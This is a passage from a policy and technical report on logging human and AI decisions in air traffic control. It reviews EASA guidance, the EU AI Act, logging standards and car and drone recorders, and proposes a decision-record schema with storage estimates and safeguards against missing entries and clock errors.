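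Gaube and colleagues describe current recording much more favourably. In an appendix that applies their framework for human oversight to air traffic control, they write that the systems "log every action made by controllers", including what controllers, pilots and supervisors say to one another, but they cite no source. Their claim is roughly right for a centre that records its screens, its telephones and the sound around each desk, but most units still have no ambient recording and so lose the spoken agreements that IFATCA describes.

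Even a complete log of the controller's actions would not show who decided, because it would omit the tool's proposals and the controller's silent consent to them. Gaube and colleagues seem to recognise this elsewhere in the appendix, where they want engineers to analyse accepted and rejected recommendations and suggest logging the wind estimates and aircraft performance behind each prediction. Those logs would show the tool's part in the climb. The paper presents them as part of good oversight, but no international minimum requires them.

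### EASA's objective for recording AI systems

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning goes further than the existing rules, but it is guidance and not yet binding. Under its objective EXP-09, the "applicant" (the organisation seeking approval for an AI system) should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and interacted with its user. EASA adds five "anticipated means of compliance", which are ways of meeting the objective that it expects to accept.

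EASA has three uses in mind for the recorded data. An air traffic provider would monitor whether it is using the system safely, the developer would check whether the system still performs as intended, and investigators would reconstruct accidents and serious incidents. For the third use, EASA considers only official safety investigations, which do not aim to establish individual responsibility. One recorder may serve all three uses, and EASA often prefers a dedicated recorder to one built into the AI system.

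Recording should begin automatically, no later than the moment the system starts operating, and continue at least until it stops. A controller might take a flight back from the software by switching off the whole system a minute before the flight comes too close to another aircraft. The recording could then end before the two aircraft met without breaking this requirement, even though one of them was still flying a clearance the software had issued. Radar and radio recordings would cover the missing minute, but not what the software had planned for it.

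For everyday monitoring, EASA wants enough data to detect when the system departs from its expected behaviour and to establish the nature, time and severity of each departure. Analysts should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the departure and, as far as possible, before it. A companion objective, EXP-08, adds the results of three automatic checks to the recorded data. They test whether the inputs fall within the conditions in which the developer has shown the system works, whether the outputs stay within the system's performance limits, and whether the system's confidence in those outputs is high enough.

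In the earlier example of the heavy aircraft that climbed too slowly, all three checks might have passed, since the software was using a standard weight. The same means of compliance also requires data for following trends over longer periods, which gives a better chance of catching the fault. An analyst with a year of predictions could see that flights to distant destinations regularly climbed more slowly than the tool expected. Radar data kept only for the 30-day minimum would not allow that comparison unless somebody had saved the results.

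The standard for investigations is stricter. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs that led up to any accident or incident, whether or not the software departed from its expected behaviour. This matters in the case of the heavy aircraft, where the software did what its makers intended.

**Degraded interaction.** The data should show when communication or cooperation between the system and its user broke down or worsened. EASA accepts that this may require recording the user's conversations with other people, or their actions at the workstation, "for instance, by means of images". Only such recordings would show that a controller was on the phone when they accepted a proposal within a second. If "images" means camera footage and not just copies of the screen, the recording would conflict with IFATCA's existing policy, which opposes visual recording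 of the workplace as an invasion of privacy.

**Unexpected behaviour.** The data should let investigators identify any unexpected system behaviour that helps to explain the event. The wording doesn't specify whose expectations count. When a delegated flight surprised a controller in de Rooij's experiment, the software had followed its rules, so a developer might say nothing unexpected had happened. Counting the user's surprise as well would be more useful, but a recorder cannot detect surprise, so someone would have to infer it from an alert or an interview.

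People entitled to the data for monitoring should have timely and complete access, along with the tools and documentation to convert them into human-readable form. They should also be able to collect data over long periods and process part of them automatically. Storage used for investigations must be reliable and retain its contents for a long time without power. Systems on board aircraft also need memory that survives a crash and a way to find it afterwards. The tools for reading the data matter as much as the storage, because a ten-year-old file in a supplier's proprietary format is of little use if the supplier has closed. EASA does not set a specific retention period for any of these data.

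These duties would still apply when a developer installs an approved model at another site, puts it to a new use, or moves it to different hardware, because EASA keeps EXP-09 in force in those cases. If Maastricht's climb predictor were installed at another centre, the developer could not assume that Maastricht's recording arrangements would be good enough there.

### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

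Binding rules are coming, though indirectly. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has undergone a substantial change, and must support monitoring by its supplier and the organisation that uses it.

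Article 12 does not apply directly to air traffic software, because the Act exempts sectors with their own safety laws, including aviation, from most of its requirements. Instead, Article 108 amends the EU's Basic Regulation on aviation safety (EASA, 2026). When the Commission adopts detailed rules for AI safety components, including those in air traffic management, it must now take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which include Article 12. "Take into account" gives EASA, which drafts the rules, more freedom than an order to apply Article 12 word for word.

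Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require suppliers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 108 does not extend this useful duty to aviation, because both articles are in Section 3, which it does not mention. Aviation rule-makers could therefore adopt a logging duty modelled on Article 12 without the six-month minimum. ICAO's 30 days would be an obvious alternative, and EXP-09 contains no figure they could start from.

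In 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed the start of the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Neither date starts a logging duty in control rooms, because that has to wait for the aviation rules.

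### EASA's first proposal and its follow-up

EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on trustworthy AI that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, for the aviation domains that Article 108 identifies. A response to that section should include some form of recording duty, and EXP-09 is EASA's most developed model for one. The final text will determine how much of EXP-09's detail becomes a rule. Ryan reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

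The second proposal, which will apply the general framework to each part of aviation, matters more to air traffic control. AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but it had not appeared by September. EASA's terms of reference list the rules concerned, including Regulation 2017/373 on air traffic management and the rules on ground equipment and controllers' licences. Regulation 2017/373 already contains Europe's duties on ambient audio and other recordings. A duty to log AI proposals could be added there, with one retention period for everything an investigator would want to compare.

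Neither the 2024 concept paper nor the first proposal would cover every tool. Both concern AI that learns from data. The first proposal, as Ryan describes it, covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so software that clears quiet night traffic on its own would be at Level 3, outside its scope. Maastricht's ARGOS is a poor fit for a second reason, since people wrote its main rules by hand.

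The draft third issue of the concept paper partly closes both gaps. According to EASA, it adds Level 3 and "symbolic AI", which reasons from explicit rules and facts instead of learned patterns. Whether ARGOS counts as symbolic AI is debatable. The AI Act's definition includes software that infers its own solutions from knowledge people have encoded, but a recital excludes systems that only execute operations automatically under rules people have defined. Mallard seems closer to the included kind because it searches for its own plans. A simple program that sends every departing flight its next radio frequency seems closer to the excluded kind.

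A recording rule that applied only to software trained on data would produce odd results. Two centres might use different software to propose the same climb, and only the one with trained software would have to log the proposal, even though the controller's part in the decision was identical at both. The distinction makes more sense for testing, because trained software can fail in ways its makers did not foresee.

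### The logging standards

Regulations usually leave the technical detail to standards bodies, and two standards on AI logging are nearly ready. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems and supplies an information model, which is a shared way of structuring the entries (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025). According to the same source, the vote on the draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. The standard has since reached the final draft stage. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, already gives it the year 2026, but it does not appear to have been published yet.

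The European draft, EN 18229-1, builds on it and is further behind. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released the draft, titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, for comment in May 2026 and plans to publish it in May 2027. CEN wrote it for AI systems in every sector and tied it to Article 12. EASA has said that it follows the work of both committees, so the standards may influence aviation rules even where they do not apply.

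The European draft defines traceability as the "ability to trace the AI system and its history". For Article 12, a note narrows this to the ability to reconstruct from the automatic logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the supplier to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

That is a test of the product. In the case of the slow climb, the logs could pass it by showing the approved version of the software doing its intended job on an aircraft of a type it was meant to handle. An investigator would still not know whether the controller had looked at the flight's destination, or how long the proposal had been on the screen. EXP-09 expressly includes the interaction with the user, so it is the better model for a control room.

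CEN's examples of events also centre on the machine, and include changes in sensor readings, accuracy, computing load, security status and data quality. But its definition also covers an expected change that fails to happen, which could be useful in a control room. If software requires a controller to acknowledge a notice and the controller does not, that counts as an event. If the software goes ahead unless the controller objects, silence is expected and might not count. The record would then be least detailed in the arrangement where an investigator most needs to know whether the controller was paying attention.

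The draft ties how long logs must be kept to the possible harm. Suppliers must determine how much traceability their system needs, partly by considering the dangerous situations it might contribute to. If the harm could be irreversible, they must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute it. For air traffic, this principle is better than a fixed number of days, but harder to program into a system that deletes logs automatically. The harm from a collision is obvious within seconds, but the storage period for an unreported near miss might have no clear end.

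### What cars and drones already record

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires cars with automated lane-keeping systems to carry a recorder that shows who was in control. These systems steer the car and control its speed on motorways while the driver stays ready to take over. The recorder must log each time the system switches on or off and why, for example because the driver used the off switch, turned the wheel or braked. It must also log each demand that the driver take over, each emergency manoeuvre and each serious failure. Every entry has a date and a time to the second, and it must be possible to identify the software version in use.

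An investigator can work out from this whether the driver or the system was in control at any moment. The log does not contain the reasoning behind each steering movement. The movements do not need separate "human" or "machine" labels, because one label covers the whole period. The regulation could label whole periods because a car has one driver and one system, and control passes between them in a single step.

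A control room would need such a log for every flight, because flights changed hands so often in de Rooij's experiment that entries for each sector or hour would have been useless. Times to the second would be precise enough if the clocks were synchronized. The car recorder's list of reasons would also work well in air traffic control. A log could show that a controller took a flight back on their own initiative, or that the software returned it because it had reached its limits. It could also show that a controller had not responded to the handback, much as the car's recorder records a takeover demand made after signs that the driver was unavailable.

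The car rule has the same weakness as EASA's start and stop records. If a driver grabs the wheel one second before a crash, the log correctly shows the driver in control at impact, although the system chose the speed and the lane. Anyone who read only the last entry would blame the wrong party. This mistake could happen more often in air traffic control, since a clearance can stay in force for many minutes.

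For another comparison, ASTM F3548, a 2021 specification for drone traffic services, describes how companies' computers share the blocks of airspace in which drones plan to fly and check them for overlaps. Its logging list includes the messages the services exchange, expected replies that never arrived, notifications to operators, the link between each operator and each plan, and flight-planning attempts that failed because of a conflict.

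Those failed attempts correspond to the rejected proposals that ordinary air traffic recordings don't capture. A drone investigator can see which plans the software rejected as well as which ones were flown. Refusals are easy to log for drones because both the request and the refusal pass between computers, whereas a controller may dismiss a tool's proposal just by looking elsewhere.

The specification links each plan to an operator, but the list does not distinguish plans drawn by a person from plans generated by the operator's software. This is understandable, because the services compare both kinds in the same way and the operator is responsible for both. A controller's employer could make the same argument for not recording whether a person or software decided a clearance, but it would then lose the information needed to repair a faulty tool.

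### Whether any rule requires a label on each decision

No air traffic rule, current or proposed, expressly requires providers to mark each decision as human or machine. This includes ICAO's minimums and EXP-09 with its five means of compliance. Article 12 of the AI Act does not require this for AI in general either. The car regulation comes closest, but it requires marking periods of control rather than individual decisions.

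In one case, when AI identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 12 requires the logs to identify who checked the results. CEN's draft also has a part on this. The lawmakers evidently thought it possible to record who reviewed a machine's output, and important enough to require where a false match might lead to an arrest. They did not extend the duty to other uses, though a controller's acceptance of a proposed climb is at least as easy to link to a person, since the controller has already signed on.

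An investigator may not need the label if the provider has recorded everything that EXP-09 calls for. For example, the log might show that a proposal appeared at 10:04:01, the controller accepted it at 10:04:09, and the computer sent the message a second later. The roles are then clear, and a field reading "human" or "machine" would add nothing.

This fails when the controller reads the proposal aloud instead of clicking on it. The tool's log then shows a proposal with no response, and the radio recording doesn't show that the clearance came from the tool. An investigator has to match the two by flight, level and time, which takes an afternoon for one incident. To learn how often its controllers follow the tool over a year, a provider would need a person or program to match every spoken clearance this way. EXP-09 does not require the applicant to record which proposal a clearance came from,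 even if both are on file.

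## What a decision record would have to contain

To know which proposal a clearance came from, a centre would need to keep a decision record for each decision. The record would name the actors, the basis, the action and the times. Most of this information already passes through the centre's computers, but someone has to collect it before the systems delete it, and decide what to do about the parts that no system holds.

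### The fields

No air traffic rule lays down what such an entry should contain. Sixteen fields would settle most of the hard cases about who decided.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Decision number | Which entry is this? |
| Flights | Which aircraft did the decision concern, including any that received no instruction? |
| Proposer | Who or what came up with the action? |
| Approver | Whose choice released it, and on what authority? |
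| Executor | Who or what sent it? |
| Monitor | Who could have stopped it? |
| Delegation in force | Had anyone given the software standing permission, for which flights and since when? |
| Inputs | What information went in, from where, and how old was it? |
| Display | What was on the controller's screen, and for how long? |
| Options | What else did the software or the controller consider, and why did they drop it? |
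| Stated confidence | How sure was the software, and of what? |
| Time limits | By when did somebody have to act or object? |
| Action sent | What exactly went to the aircraft, and when? |
| Pilot's reply | Did the crew accept, refuse or misunderstand? |
| Later changes | Did anyone amend, cancel or take over the action? |
| Replaced decision | Which earlier decision does this one supersede? |

For a person, the role fields need a staff number and the position where they had signed on. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for managing large numbers of AI agents, treats a human approval as evidence in itself and lists what to record about it: the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision, the time and any modifications. Recording authority would show whether the person who accepted a proposal was a trainee.

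For software, the entry should give the version number and point to an archived copy of the settings, because the version number alone does not determine how the software behaves. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of how researchers use AI to steer large computations, notes that a model's decision can also depend on its saved state, the preparation of its data, its estimate of its own uncertainty and the rule that turns its output into an action. For example, two centres could run the same climb predictor and get different proposals because one of them requires a wider margin.

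The record would have to give the source and age of each input. An airliner at 480 knots covers about 0.13 nautical miles a second, so a position that is 8 seconds old is more than a nautical mile behind the aircraft, and the separation minimum may be only 5 nautical miles. Software normally corrects for this by projecting the position forward. An investigator can check the projection only if the record gives the time of the measurement and the time the software used it.

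Ordinary logs are weakest on rejected options. *Brain API* (2026) describes experimental software that decides which actions AI agents may take, and compares two records of such decisions. One was the log of an ordinary checker, which receives a single proposed action and admits or rejects it. The other also held the alternatives and the reason each one failed. The researchers checked both records for answers to six auditor's questions, including why the software had rejected each alternative. The fuller record contained answers to all six, and the log to two. This result was nearly guaranteed, since a checker that never receives the alternatives can't log them, but a data link recorder doesn't receive them either.

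With the fuller record alone, the researchers could also check that the software had chosen the highest-ranked option that passed the rules. This check is much quicker than a replay, but it would miss a climb proposal based on the wrong weight, because the choice would still match the ranking.

In a control room, the record also needs to show whether each option was displayed. Planning software that searches many combinations could record every option it displayed, the best few of the others with the reason each was dropped, and a count of the rest.

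EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* calls for AI systems to be able to indicate how confident they are in an output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. The entry should include that figure as the controller saw it and what it refers to. "95%" might be the probability that an aircraft will reach its level in time, or that two flights will stay 5 miles apart. A provider can test the figures once their meaning is recorded. If a tool attaches 95% to 200 proposals, about 10 should turn out wrong, and 30 would show that the tool is overconfident. The field should stay empty for a controller's own decisions, because a number given afterwards would only be part of a justification.

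The record would have to contain two time limits: the last moment at which the action would still work, and the moment at which the proposal lapses or, under a veto arrangement, takes effect automatically. Without the second, nobody could tell whether a controller who raised no objection had five seconds to respond or fifty.

The last two fields link a clearance to the one that replaces it. If a controller stops a descent early, the new clearance gets its own entry, which gives the number of the old one, and the old entry gets a dated note of the change. An investigator can then trace the changes in either direction, which helps most when a controller has taken a flight back from the software and one of the software's clearances is still in force.

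### Writing the links in PROV

Computer scientists already have a standard way to express links like these. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards consortium W3C, is a general model of provenance, the history of how something came about. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, such as a person, an organisation or running software, bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Named relations such as "used", "was associated with" and "acted on behalf of" connect them.

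| Fields | How PROV could express them |
|---|---|
| Decision number | The name of a bundle, which is a set of statements that can have a history of its own |
| Flights | Entities, one for each aircraft |
| Proposer, approver, executor, monitor | Agents associated with the activities of proposing, approving and sending, each with a stated role |
| Delegation in force | "Acted on behalf of", with the terms of the delegation as a plan |
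| Inputs, display | Entities that an activity "used", each with a time |
| Options | Entities that the proposing activity generated, with the reason for rejection as an added attribute |
| Stated confidence, time limits | Added attributes of the proposal |
| Action sent, pilot's reply | Entities that the controller's side and the crew generated |
| Later changes | Invalidation, the moment when an entity ceases to be valid |
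| Replaced decision | "Was derived from", marked as a revision if the new clearance amends the old one |

W3C's PROV model suits delegation well. It defines a delegate as receiving authority and responsibility for a specific activity, while the agent it acts for keeps some responsibility for the outcome. For example, a student may act for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the model does not specify to what degree. A record could likewise show planning software acting for a controller, who acts for the service provider, without dividing the decision into percentages. However, an accident report should not copy PROV's definition of an agent, because that definition assigns software a kind of responsibility that software cannot bear.

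PROV also allows an activity to use one thing and produce another without the second deriving from the first, as when a painter mixes a colour and never applies it to the canvas. Similarly, a controller may speak a clearance that matches a proposal on the screen without having based it on the proposal. The record can state that the proposal was on the screen. Recording that the clearance was derived from it should require better evidence than the match, such as a click that copied the proposal into the message.

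Links help people trace errors. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to AI agents and applied it to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. A language model compares simulated results for each layer and chooses the settings for the next, so one bad choice can affect the rest of the print. The links let a user trace a faulty result back to the prompt and data behind it, or start from bad data and find everything it affected. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between sensors and simulation was still under development. A service provider would want both kinds of search. If a wind forecast proved wrong, the provider could list every clearance whose proposal had relied on it.

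Existing provenance models need additions to record the human side of a decision. *LLMography* (2026), a method for documenting people's work with language models, notes that general provenance models do not specify how to represent accepted suggestions, rejected alternatives or a person's validation of a result. *Human--AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) finds that the newer extensions, including the one from Oak Ridge, record what the model or agent did but leave out the user's state and assessment. A control centre that adopted one of these extensions unchanged would record much more about its software than about its controllers.

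PROV also has no direct way to record that one piece of evidence supports or contradicts another, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such records for AI agents. An investigator would want a link showing, for example, that a radar track of a slow climb contradicts a prediction of a fast one. But that link is better left out of the original entry, because it depends on a comparison that somebody makes later.

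### One descent, three records

This example is invented. Flights 214 and 680 are both heading roughly east at 37,000 feet on converging tracks. If nobody acts, they will pass 3 nautical miles apart at about 14:15. Flight 214 receives a data link clearance to descend to 35,000 feet. Eastbound flights normally use odd thousands at these heights, so 36,000 feet would put it among westbound traffic. The centre's surveillance and message recordings contain the following.

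| Time | Recording | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07:31.4 | Data link | Clearance to descend to 35,000 feet goes to 214 |
| 14:07:49.8 | Data link | The crew accepts |
| 14:07:58.0 | Surveillance | 214 leaves 37,000 feet |
| 14:10:02.0 | Surveillance | 214 levels off at 35,000 feet |
| 14:15:10.0 | Surveillance | 214 passes 3.0 miles from 680 and 2,000 feet below it |

A decision record would have to show whether the controller thought of the descent, accepted it from a planning tool or had delegated both flights to the software, because these recordings would be identical, to the tenth of a second, in all three cases.

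| Field | Controller's own idea | Accepted proposal | Software under delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision number | 5120 | 5120 | 5120 |
| Flights | 214, 680 | 214, 680 | 214, 680 |
| Proposer | Controller 17 | Planner 4.2, settings C | Planner 4.2, settings C |
| Approver | Controller 17, at 14:07:31.2 | Controller 17, at 14:07:31.2 | Planner 4.2, at 14:07:31.2 |
| Executor | Ground computer | Planner 4.2 | Planner 4.2 |
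| Monitor | Controller 22, same sector | Controller 22, same sector | Controller 17 |
| Delegation in force | None | None | 214 and 680, given by controller 17 at 13:58:40.6 |
| Inputs | Tracks on the screen; distance tool's result of 3.0 miles | Positions measured at 14:07:05.1 and used at 14:07:09.0; 12:00 wind forecast | Positions measured at 14:07:25.1 and used at 14:07:29.0; 12:00 wind forecast |
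| Display | Distance tool open on both flights, 14:06:52.3 to 14:07:05.6 | Proposal, 14:07:12.0 to 14:07:31.2 | New level beside 214 from 14:07:31.4, with no earlier notice |
| Options rejected | None captured | 36,000 feet (oncoming traffic); left turn for 214 (4 extra miles). Neither shown | 36,000 feet (oncoming traffic); left turn for 214 (4 extra miles). Neither shown |
| Stated confidence | None | 98% that the flights stay separated | 98% that the flights stay separated |
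| Time limits | None captured | Act by 14:11:00 | Act by 14:11:00 |
| Action sent | Descend to 35,000 feet, 14:07:31.4 | Descend to 35,000 feet, 14:07:31.4 | Descend to 35,000 feet, 14:07:31.4 |
| Pilot's reply | Accepted, 14:07:49.8 | Accepted, 14:07:49.8 | Accepted, 14:07:49.8 |
| Later changes | None | None | None |
| Replaced decision | 4987, the clearance to 37,000 feet | 4987, the clearance to 37,000 feet | 4987, the clearance to 37,000 feet |

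In the first version, the controller measured the distance between the two flights 39 seconds before the clearance went out, which is good evidence of a human decision. In the second, the proposal was on the screen for 19.2 seconds before the controller accepted it. That was long enough to check it, though the entry can't show that the controller did. In the third, the controller had last done anything about flight 214 almost nine minutes earlier. In PROV's notation, the delegation would be a single line:

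`actedOnBehalfOf(planner-4.2, controller-17, approve-5120)`

A screen recording would also separate the three versions, but nobody could search a year of video for every accepted proposal.

The tenths of a second matter in the second version because the controller's click and the outgoing message fall within the same second. If times were recorded only to the whole second, an investigator could not rule out that a software fault had sent the message before the controller approved it.

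The record contains the least when the controller came up with the idea. Controllers also weigh options and feel more or less sure of them, but they do it in their heads, so a reader who compares the columns could easily conclude that the machine thought harder about the descent. "None captured" is a better entry than a blank or "none" because it makes clear that the controller's reasoning was not recorded.

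### Decisions that leave no action

Some decisions result in nothing being sent to any aircraft. A controller may see an alert and leave the traffic alone, software may hold back a proposal, or either may wait. These cases fit PROV awkwardly because it describes things that happened, but invalidation helps by recording when something expires or is used up. In one of W3C's examples, a bar's two-for-one beer offer ends when a customer redeems it or when happy hour is over. A proposal can also end by being used or by expiring, and the record can show that it expired unused at 14:11:00.

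A workable rule is to open an entry only when a person or a program has identified something that might need a response, and to close it with whatever followed, even if nothing did. CEN's draft definition of an event allows this. Recording every moment at which nobody acted would be useless. With twenty aircraft, software that checks each of the 190 pairs every five seconds makes 136,800 checks an hour, and nearly all of them rightly lead to nothing.

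Every conflict alert should open an entry, even if the controller doesn't respond to it. The field for the controller's reaction needs more options than yes and no, because controllers can respond in several ways. Gaube and colleagues list accepting a recommendation, overriding it, modifying it, checking with somebody else, switching the function off and referring the problem to technical staff. The field should also include "no action recorded" rather than "ignored", because the controller may have looked at the alert and known that one of the aircraft was about to turn.

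A decision record should also cover requests for a person to take over. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* treats an unavailable human as a failure that the rules must provide for in advance, with a time limit, another approver, a safe fallback or a stop. If software asks a controller to take a flight back and nobody answers, the entry should show when the time limit ran out and which of the other measures followed.

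**A withheld proposal.** Software should automatically record a withheld proposal when it predicted a loss of separation but displayed no solution, or when a filter removed its top-ranked option. A looser rule would fill the record with discarded options that nobody needs. The entry should name the filter, such as a setting that hides any proposal with a stated confidence below 90%. Otherwise an investigator might wrongly conclude that the tool had found no solution to the conflict.

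A decision record would have to include choices to wait. *TRACE* (2026), a format for recording AI agents' commitments, gives an example. A mission planner considers a northern route with a reported 0.92 chance of success, but may not clear it yet because the conditions differ too much from those the model covers. The planner records "defer", the missing evidence (a current observation of the route) and a remedy (a drone check). Air traffic software that predicts a conflict and waits could do the same, with an entry such as "waiting for 680 to report its speed; next check 14:09:00". The entry would also give the controller something to look at in the meantime.

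A controller's choice to wait is the hardest non-event to record, because from outside it looks like not noticing. It should create an entry only when normal work has left a sign of it. Suppose a controller runs the distance tool on two flights, the result is below the minimum, and no clearance follows within two minutes. The entry can then show the check and the absence of a clearance, but not whether the controller was waiting deliberately or had been distracted. If a controller forgot a flight altogether, as both controllers did at Yaizu, no entry would be created until the conflict alert triggered one.

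### How much storage it would take

Maastricht, a realistic example of a large centre, handled an average of 5,600 flights a day from June to September 2025, with a record of 5,831 on 4 July (EUROCONTROL, 2026). *Air Traffic Controller Task Demand via Graph Neural Networks* (Henderson, Gould and colleagues, 2025) used three months of data from one sector above London, with 46,570 flights and 116,614 clearances, or about 2.5 clearances per flight. Most flights in that sector are climbing or descending, so the figure is probably high for an upper-airspace centre like Maastricht.

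The other assumptions are guesses on the generous side:

- The centre handles 6,000 flights a day, and each flight crosses three sectors. This gives 45,000 clearances.
- Delegations, rejected proposals and non-events double that to 90,000 entries.
- An entry takes 10 kilobytes, roughly 10,000 characters. Bulky inputs such as the weather forecast sit in one shared file, and the entries refer to it.

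The entries alone would then take up 0.9 gigabytes a day, or 27 gigabytes over 30 days, only slightly more than 30 days of ambient audio from a single desk. If long lists of rejected options made every entry ten times larger, 30 days of entries would still fit into 270 gigabytes.

Screen images need far more storage. *Creating an Indisputable Record*, a paper by EIZO, which makes control room monitors and recorders, puts one uncompressed frame of a typical controller's display at about 12 megabytes, or 720 megabytes a second at 60 frames a second. EIZO says its lossless compression can reach up to 30,000 to 1, which is possible because little on a radar display changes from one frame to the next. A more cautious planner might assume 1,000 to 1. The estimates below assume that 40 screens run all day and that a single still image compresses by 20 to 1.

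| What the centre keeps | One day | 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Entries only | 0.9 GB | 27 GB |
| Entries and one still image for each | 55 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Entries and continuous video, compressed 30,000 to 1 | 84 GB | 2.5 TB |
| Entries and continuous video, compressed 1,000 to 1 | 2.5 TB | 75 TB |
| Entries and continuous video, uncompressed | 2,500 TB | 75,000 TB |

At the manufacturer's best ratio, a full day of video takes only about 50% more space than one still image per decision, and it also covers the moments between decisions. The space needed depends heavily on whether a real traffic display comes near that ratio, so a provider should measure it on its own screens first. A large centre could afford even the 75 terabytes needed at the cautious ratio. The entries alone take little enough space to keep for years.

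### The cost to controllers

Controllers have little attention to spare for recording their reasons. A busy sector might take 30 flights an hour, or 75 clearances at 2.5 per flight. If the controller spent ten seconds typing a reason for each clearance, that would take 12.5 minutes of every hour, mostly when traffic was heaviest. Controllers should not be given this extra work, because a few seconds can decide whether two aircraft lose separation.

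Typed reasons would also be poor evidence. Controllers would write most of them after the decision, so they would justify the decision rather than record its basis. A menu of reasons would be quicker but probably worse, because controllers under pressure would learn to pick the first entry.

Nearly all the fields can come from work that controllers already do. The sign-on log supplies identities, the message system supplies the action and the reply, and the display software supplies what was on screen and when. Skysoft-ATM's *Evidence Capture*, a datasheet for a commercial control room recorder, describes screen recording synchronised with voice and with every action on the input devices. Opening the distance tool on two flights is better evidence of a controller's thinking than a menu choice would be, and it takes no extra effort to record.

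Spoken clearances are harder to record because the action exists only as sound. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) explains that today's automatic safety warnings draw on surveillance data, and works towards software that follows the spoken procedures themselves, such as the pilot's readback. Similar software could fill in the flight, the level and the reply from the radio channel. It would sometimes make transcription errors, so each field taken from speech should link to the audio. It would also record slips of the tongue as spoken. At Yaizu, the entry would correctly have named flight 907, which the trainee instructed, even though the trainee meant a different flight. The mismatch with the rest of the traffic might even have set off a warning.

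Capturing the record from normal work also has drawbacks. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly instead of examining it, and a record with acceptance times to the tenth of a second would give managers the data to set such targets. Some controllers might instead open the distance tool before every click so that the record shows a check. This would be harmless in light traffic but distracting in heavy traffic, and it would make the tool's use weaker evidence of what the controller was thinking.

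A short spoken remark also seems worth including. A controller who rejects a proposal or overrides a delegated flight could press a key and say a few words, such as "military area opening", when there is time. This would record the controller's reason within a minute or so of the decision, before hindsight had much chance to alter it. The remark has to be optional, and no one should draw conclusions from a missing remark, because the decisions that most need explaining will often leave no time to speak.

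## Keeping the record complete, in order and unaltered

A centre could fill in every field for every decision and still have a misleading record. Entries can go missing when a computer crashes or falls behind, and two computers' clocks can differ. Somebody can change an entry afterwards, or software can write a false entry about its own actions. These faults need different safeguards. The best known, the hash chain, does nothing about clocks that differ or entries that were false when written.

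### Missing entries

A recorder is most likely to lose entries in heavy traffic, when investigators are most likely to need them. If planning software sends 90 entries in a burst and the recorder can store only 60, the record will show less activity than there was.

The simplest safeguard is a sequence number. If the planning software numbers each entry before sending it, a recorder that holds entries 5119, 5120 and 5123 is missing two. The software has to do the numbering, because if the recorder numbered entries as they arrived, a lost entry would leave no gap. Losses at the end of a log are harder to spot, since a gap only appears when a later entry arrives. The software should therefore send a short message every few seconds giving the number of its latest entry. If those messages stop at 10:06:10, investigators at least know when the record ended.

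Sequence numbers can't reveal an event that the software never numbered. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the records kept by programs that run AI agents. One widely used program, SWE-agent, accepts only one action at a time from the AI model. When a model proposed several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single action, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, it left rejected replies of this or a similar kind out of the records of 19 of 28 runs, and each record still looked complete.

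People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a visible gap in the record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm that requires a person to approve certain emails before an AI agent sends them. The firm has lost an hour of its approval log, and an email from that hour has no approval on file. Zhao argues that an auditor should call the case undecidable and report the lost log as a separate fault. The same should apply in a control centre. If an hour of the display log is gone, a missing acceptance click is no evidence that software sent a climb instruction without permission.

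### Clocks that disagree

Suppose a controller has delegated a flight to planning software. The software sends the flight a climb clearance, and one second later the controller takes the flight back. The software's clock is 0.7 seconds fast and the display's clock is 0.8 seconds slow, so they differ by 1.5 seconds.

| Event | True time | Clock error | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sends the climb | 10:05:20.0 | 0.7 seconds fast | 10:05:20.7 |
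| Controller takes the flight back | 10:05:21.0 | 0.8 seconds slow | 10:05:20.2 |

The software sent the climb clearance while it still controlled the flight, but the record shows the controller taking the flight back half a second before the clearance. Investigators would conclude from the record that the software had sent the clearance after losing control of the flight, and the provider might withdraw the software from service. Investigators should instead be asking whether the controller noticed the climb.

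Both clocks comply with the international rule. *Annex 11* (2018), with amendments up to 2020, requires clocks in air traffic units to be within 30 seconds of Coordinated Universal Time, or within one second where the unit uses data link. UK CAA's *SERA.3401 General* sets the same one-second limit for data link, and the Union of India's *Section 130 in The Aircraft Rules, 1937* repeats both limits. Since the limits apply to each clock separately, two clocks can differ by up to two seconds with data link and up to a minute without it.

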